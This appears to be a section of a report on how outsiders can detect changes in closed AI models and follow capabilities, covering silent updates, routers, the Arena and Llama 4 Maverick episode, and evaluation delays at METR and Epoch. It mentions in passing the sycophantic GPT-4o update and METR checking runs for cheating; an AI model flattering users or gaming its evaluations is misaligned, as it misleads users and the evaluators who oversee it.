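| Border inputs | First token at minimum temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 | Hidden reasoning |

The researchers tested border inputs on a larger set of models than they used for the other methods, so the small gap between the last two AUC figures means little. The distance test does worse here than in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, mainly because many of the model changes were much smaller. The distance test may still be good enough for a customer who only wants to know whether a provider has swapped in a different model.

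### Changes that leave the weights alone

A model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same, as happened when OpenAI changed how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned in ChatGPT. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, so people who had chosen more reasoning got less than before. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day.

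The tests described above would probably have missed this change because they run through an API, and the change affected ChatGPT. A user could have timed the answers to a fixed set of hard questions every day, but would have needed to start before 10 January, and response times also depend on how busy the servers are.

Routers make testing harder because the model that answers can depend on the question. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to its reasoning models. On 3 October, it began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had chosen automatic selection or a non-reasoning model. A tester who sent the letter "x" every hour would never have triggered either route. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but people in distress are unlikely to think to ask.

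Heavy use can also change which model answers. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which they couldn't select themselves. A researcher who tried to put 1,100 questions to GPT-5.4 Thinking in the app might have tested two models. OpenAI announced this, but someone who didn't know about it could easily have mistaken the switch for an update.

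Some changes are accidents that the provider doesn't notice at first either. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that faults in its serving systems had made Claude's answers worse. Citing that report, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues say the faults went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

A partial fault like this is hard to find with a small test. If each request has an independent 16% chance of being affected, there is a 59% chance that three requests will all miss the fault, but only a 3% chance that 20 will. The tester also has to recognise a bad answer. If the fault reduced accuracy from 80% to 55% on affected requests, average accuracy over all requests would fall only to 76%, and detecting that drop reliably would take more than 1,100 questions.

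System prompts can have larger effects. In three incidents in 2025, xAI ran Grok on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 didn't affect the API, so a researcher who tested only the API could have correctly reported no change while Claude Code's users were complaining.

Outsiders need to choose prompts that test the part of the system they care about. Someone worried about biology filters could save a set of borderline biology questions, ask them every week and count the refusals. Large changes would show up fairly quickly. In the 2023 study, 100 sensitive questions were enough to show that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer.

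### What to do after an alarm

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their cheap test as an alarm and investigating more fully when it goes off. This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, which could check a model every hour for a few dollars a year and rerun its own questions only when the model seemed to have changed. The hospital or bank would still need enough questions to detect the kinds of decline that matter to it.

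A statistical test for changes is less useful for judging safety. Such a test might have shown that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had changed the model, but not that the model had become sycophantic. A repair and a new dangerous ability can produce equally large statistical differences. If the test detects a change, a regulator still learns that earlier safety results may no longer apply and has a reason to ask the developer what changed.

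Developers could settle some of these questions with cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer. Chauvin and colleagues describe one scheme, zkLLM, that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a chatbot. A faster scheme, TOPLOC, needs the provider's cooperation. A proof about the model also wouldn't show whether the developer had changed a filter or router in front of it.

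For now, an outsider who wants to track a closed model has to save prompts, settings and dated answers before the model changes. Once the developer withdraws the old version, nobody outside the company can collect answers from it.

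## Can the public still follow how capabilities change?

People outside the AI companies can still see that the best public models keep improving, and roughly how fast. They have a harder time telling how much one named product has changed since last year, or repeating an old test on the same model. Public records also mostly leave out the newest models inside the companies.

### What a capability record needs

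Suppose a newspaper reports that a model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 60% in March to 70% in September. Readers can conclude that the model improved only if they know which version took each test, when that version was in use, and whether the settings were the same. Others must also be able to rerun the tests, in case the scoring was wrong or the March score was low by chance. Rolling releases can make it harder to establish these details and to repeat the tests.

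| What readers need | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A stable identity | The provider points the name to another model | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` referred to three models within 83 days |
| A known date | The provider records a change late | OpenAI's notes first mention a January 2026 cut in ChatGPT's thinking time in February |
| Fixed settings | The provider changes a default | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort for 34 days |
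| A chance to rerun the test | The provider withdraws the old model | Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview after 111 days |

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

The best-known case of mistaken identity happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. (It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.) A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning, ignoring ties, is:

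1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%.

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, but Arena's visitors had been voting on a different version, `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) reposted Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to Arena.

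The downloadable version of Maverick did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quoted a user on X who found it in 32nd place.

The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the tested model's name. That word was the only hint that the released model was different.

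Arena could correct the ranking quickly because it could run the released weights. If Meta had offered Maverick only through an API, Arena would have had to trust that it was getting the same model as ordinary customers.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Meta had tested many other versions too. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million Arena battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 to look for models that companies were testing anonymously. They found 10 from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 from Meta counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models in Arena.

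When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score may be high both because the version is better and because it happened to get generous voters. Even if all the versions are identical, the highest of several noisy scores will on average be too high.

Singh and colleagues disagreed with Arena about the size of this effect. Their paper gives inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the larger numbers depend entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the scores would vary.

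A rough calculation supports Arena on the effect of luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. But after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's standard error is only about 6.3 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high (2.25 × 6.3), which is close to Arena's estimate.

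Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, since each was about 20 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores for the same model will publish the higher one.

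Larger gains require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. Two versions of Cohere's bigger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if the version voters prefer is also the most capable. But OpenAI's users preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update in tests, and Arena's voters preferred Meta's customised Maverick to the released one.

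Companies can also train on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resemble Arena's. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment doesn't measure how many points a company could gain on Arena itself, but it shows that a model can improve at one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

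The public loses information when scores go unpublished, even if the published scores aren't distorted. Willison complained that Arena's first reply skipped over this point. Publishing Meta's 27 scores would show how much models from the same family can vary with different post-training. By May 2025, Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and just over 400 of public ones.

### What Arena requires now

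Arena has since closed the gap that Meta used. In September 2025 the policy of LMArena (2025) marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from before its release, until enough new votes arrived. It didn't yet require the tested and released models to be the same. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included stricter conditions for companies that want a public score before release:

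- the company must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release
- it must release the model within two weeks of the score
- it must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days

If the company breaks any of these conditions, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. In October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* added that the release had to be global and generally accessible, which rules out a preview for a few selected customers.

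The new votes largely solve the problem of luck, because a company can't choose among them once it has released the model. They don't stop a company from choosing the version that voters find most charming. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting companies to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena has done neither, and still lets companies test several versions and gives them the results privately. It says private testing is open to everyone, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025.

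The 30-day rule is also hard to apply to names that a company can move from one model to another. OpenAI replaced the first model behind `chat-latest` after 23 days, but customers could keep using the name. It is unclear whether a company that does this has kept "the model" accessible for 30 days or withdrawn it a week early.

### How evaluators label versions and settings

Arena's labels are more precise than they used to be. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* includes names such as `gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh (codex-harness)`, which specifies the model, its reasoning effort and the software around it. Arena sometimes adds a date where the provider has none, as in `gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210`, so that a later model doesn't inherit the score. It can also separate votes by date, and in July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards, without explaining why.

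But Arena isn't consistent. In May 2026 it added `gpt-5.5-instant` without a date, and the changelog has no later entry for the model, although OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June. On 2 March it added the date 7 February to the name of an older version of xAI's `grok-imagine-image` and gave the undated name to the newest version. Someone comparing rankings from February and April would see the same name in both and could easily miss that it now referred to a different model.

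Evaluators also label previews inconsistently. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro only as previews, but Arena listed the first as `gemini-3-pro` and the second as `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, while METR's log omits "preview" from both names. A historian working from these lists could wrongly conclude that Google had finished Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its tables have separate columns for a model's group, version ID and release date. The ID `gemini-3.5-flash_high` includes the reasoning effort, and `gpt-5.2-pro-2025-12-11-webapp` suggests that the result came from a web app rather than the API. These details are enough for a reader to work out what Epoch measured.

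Epoch's main score now uses each model's strongest result across all its settings, according to the news site AIgazine. This suits people who want to know what a model can do at its best, as safety testers usually do. But customers who use the default setting may get much weaker results, and a model with six effort levels has more chances to score well than a model with one.

A score can also change because the evaluator has changed the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that Epoch had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks, seven of which fed into the index. In September and October, Arena changed how it calculated two of its scores for agents, and many models moved on at least one of them. Arena promised to publish recalculated figures for older results, which people need to compare models across the change.

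### Can slow evaluations keep up?

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

Seven weeks is enough for an automated benchmark or an Arena vote, but it is tight for METR. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. These could in theory be done in a day, but with repairs, reruns and checks for cheating, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

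METR has sometimes been much slower in practice. It added Gemini 3 Pro to its tracker on 3 February 2026, 77 days after Google released the preview and 16 days before Google released the next one. It took 55 days to add Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one day to add Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added o3 and o4-mini on the day of their release. METR had tested both models before then, so early access can make up for a slow test.

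Some newer tests are slow because the tasks are long. In MirrorCode, which Epoch and METR developed, models have to rebuild real programs from scratch, and Epoch lets them work for weeks. If a tester accessed the model through an alias, the provider could replace the model partway through the test.

METR's tracker gained no new entries for much of 2026. It added eight between 3 February and 8 May, ending with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found that the 8 May entry was still the latest on 6 October. By then METR's tasks had become too easy. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In August it still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it hadn't measured.

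On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The public record has therefore resumed with a broader range of tasks, but only after a long gap during which several companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

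How much such a delay matters depends on what someone wants to know. A change of leader on Epoch's index can reflect a very small improvement. In November 2024, Google's `gemini-exp-1114`, a version of ChatGPT-4o and Google's `gemini-exp-1121` each took first place on Arena within eight days. Singh and colleagues thought Google had probably been testing several versions at once, since a company is unlikely to develop two leading models in a week. A late result for a former leader still shows the minimum that AI can do, which is useful to someone following the field but much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model's replacement.

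### Retired snapshots and published studies

Most people can no longer repeat the 2023 study that compared two versions of GPT-4, because OpenAI has shut down both snapshots. Readers can still check the saved answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor needed access to both versions to correct the mistaken reading of the prime-number results. If the March version had lasted only 111 days, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did, OpenAI would have withdrawn it on 3 July 2023, before the study appeared, and the two couldn't have run their test.

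There seems to be no reliable count of published studies that depend on models nobody can use any more, but METR's experience gives some idea of the problem. When it introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available, though METR left others out because they needed different software or had been far behind the best models.

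Evaluators drop old models too. Google's Android Bench, which tests models on Android development, archived Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models on 8 July 2026, the day it announced its move to a new testing framework. Anthropic planned to keep Sonnet 4.5 in service until 30 November. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had practically stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires.

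Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using downloadable models. On Epoch's index, the best downloadable models in 2026 have been only about four months behind the best closed ones on average. But a study of a downloadable model can't show whether ChatGPT gives good medical advice, because that depends on OpenAI's model, filters and instructions.

For closed models, developers could offer researchers an archive of retired snapshots. To limit the cost, which is the main objection, a developer could load each snapshot for one week every three months and answer the questions researchers had submitted since the last session. Someone checking a published result can usually wait that long. The developer would have to decide whether to run old models behind its newest safety filters, since the filters would make the archive safer but could change the answers.

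Publishing the detailed results of each test takes even fewer resources. METR does this, so other people can reexamine its conclusions even after a model is no longer available. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the time horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Researchers can use saved results to find mistakes in the analysis, but not to learn how an old model would do on a new task.

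### The case that frequent releases help

Frequent releases also make progress easier to follow in some ways. During the year that GPT-4 led, outsiders had little way to tell whether progress had slowed or companies were preparing something much better. A new model every few weeks gives outsiders many more results with known dates.

More frequent releases make estimates of progress more precise, but precision grows more slowly than the number of releases. An outsider might estimate how much a company's models improve in a year from scores on a capability index that are typically off by 3 points. With three releases, at the start, middle and end of the year, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.2 points. With 13 releases a month apart, it falls by a little over a third, to about 2.7. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a company often builds several versions from the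 same initial training and evaluators give them the same tests, so the errors tend to be similar. But monthly results would show a change of pace much sooner.

Public records have also improved since 2023. OpenAI and Google keep dated changelogs, and Arena has logged changes to its leaderboard since July 2025. A patient reader can reconstruct most of a well-known model's history.

A smooth trend can still be misleading. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. More releases would add points to METR's chart without correcting this problem.

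The tests may also differ too much from real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much less on real research tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. He also thinks the gap is growing. METR warns that its older tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Frequent releases therefore help outsiders follow the best public models as a group. They don't help someone who depends on one product and needs to know what last Tuesday's update did to it. That person has to combine several kinds of record:

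| Record | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's changelog | Announced releases, redirects and retirements | Silent updates, and usually the size of a change |
| Model card | Safety results for particular versions | Later updates under the same name |
| Arena | What visitors prefer, often within days of release | Faults that voters like or don't notice |
| Epoch's index | The broad trend across many benchmarks | Small updates and skills outside its benchmarks |
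| METR's time horizons | Progress on long software tasks | Models METR hasn't had time to test |
| Repeated statistical tests | Changes behind an unchanged API name | Whether the change was good or dangerous |

### Models that outsiders never see

None of these records regularly covers models that a company uses only internally. METR got a rare look at some of these models in 2026, when it spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

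Anthropic's own card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. He thinks the internal results make that hard to believe.

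The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A company can also release models often without releasing its newest ones. Arena added four new Claude models between 2 September and 14 October 2026, while a model that Anthropic had finished training in July, called Model 2 in the report, was still unreleased when METR published its findings in November.
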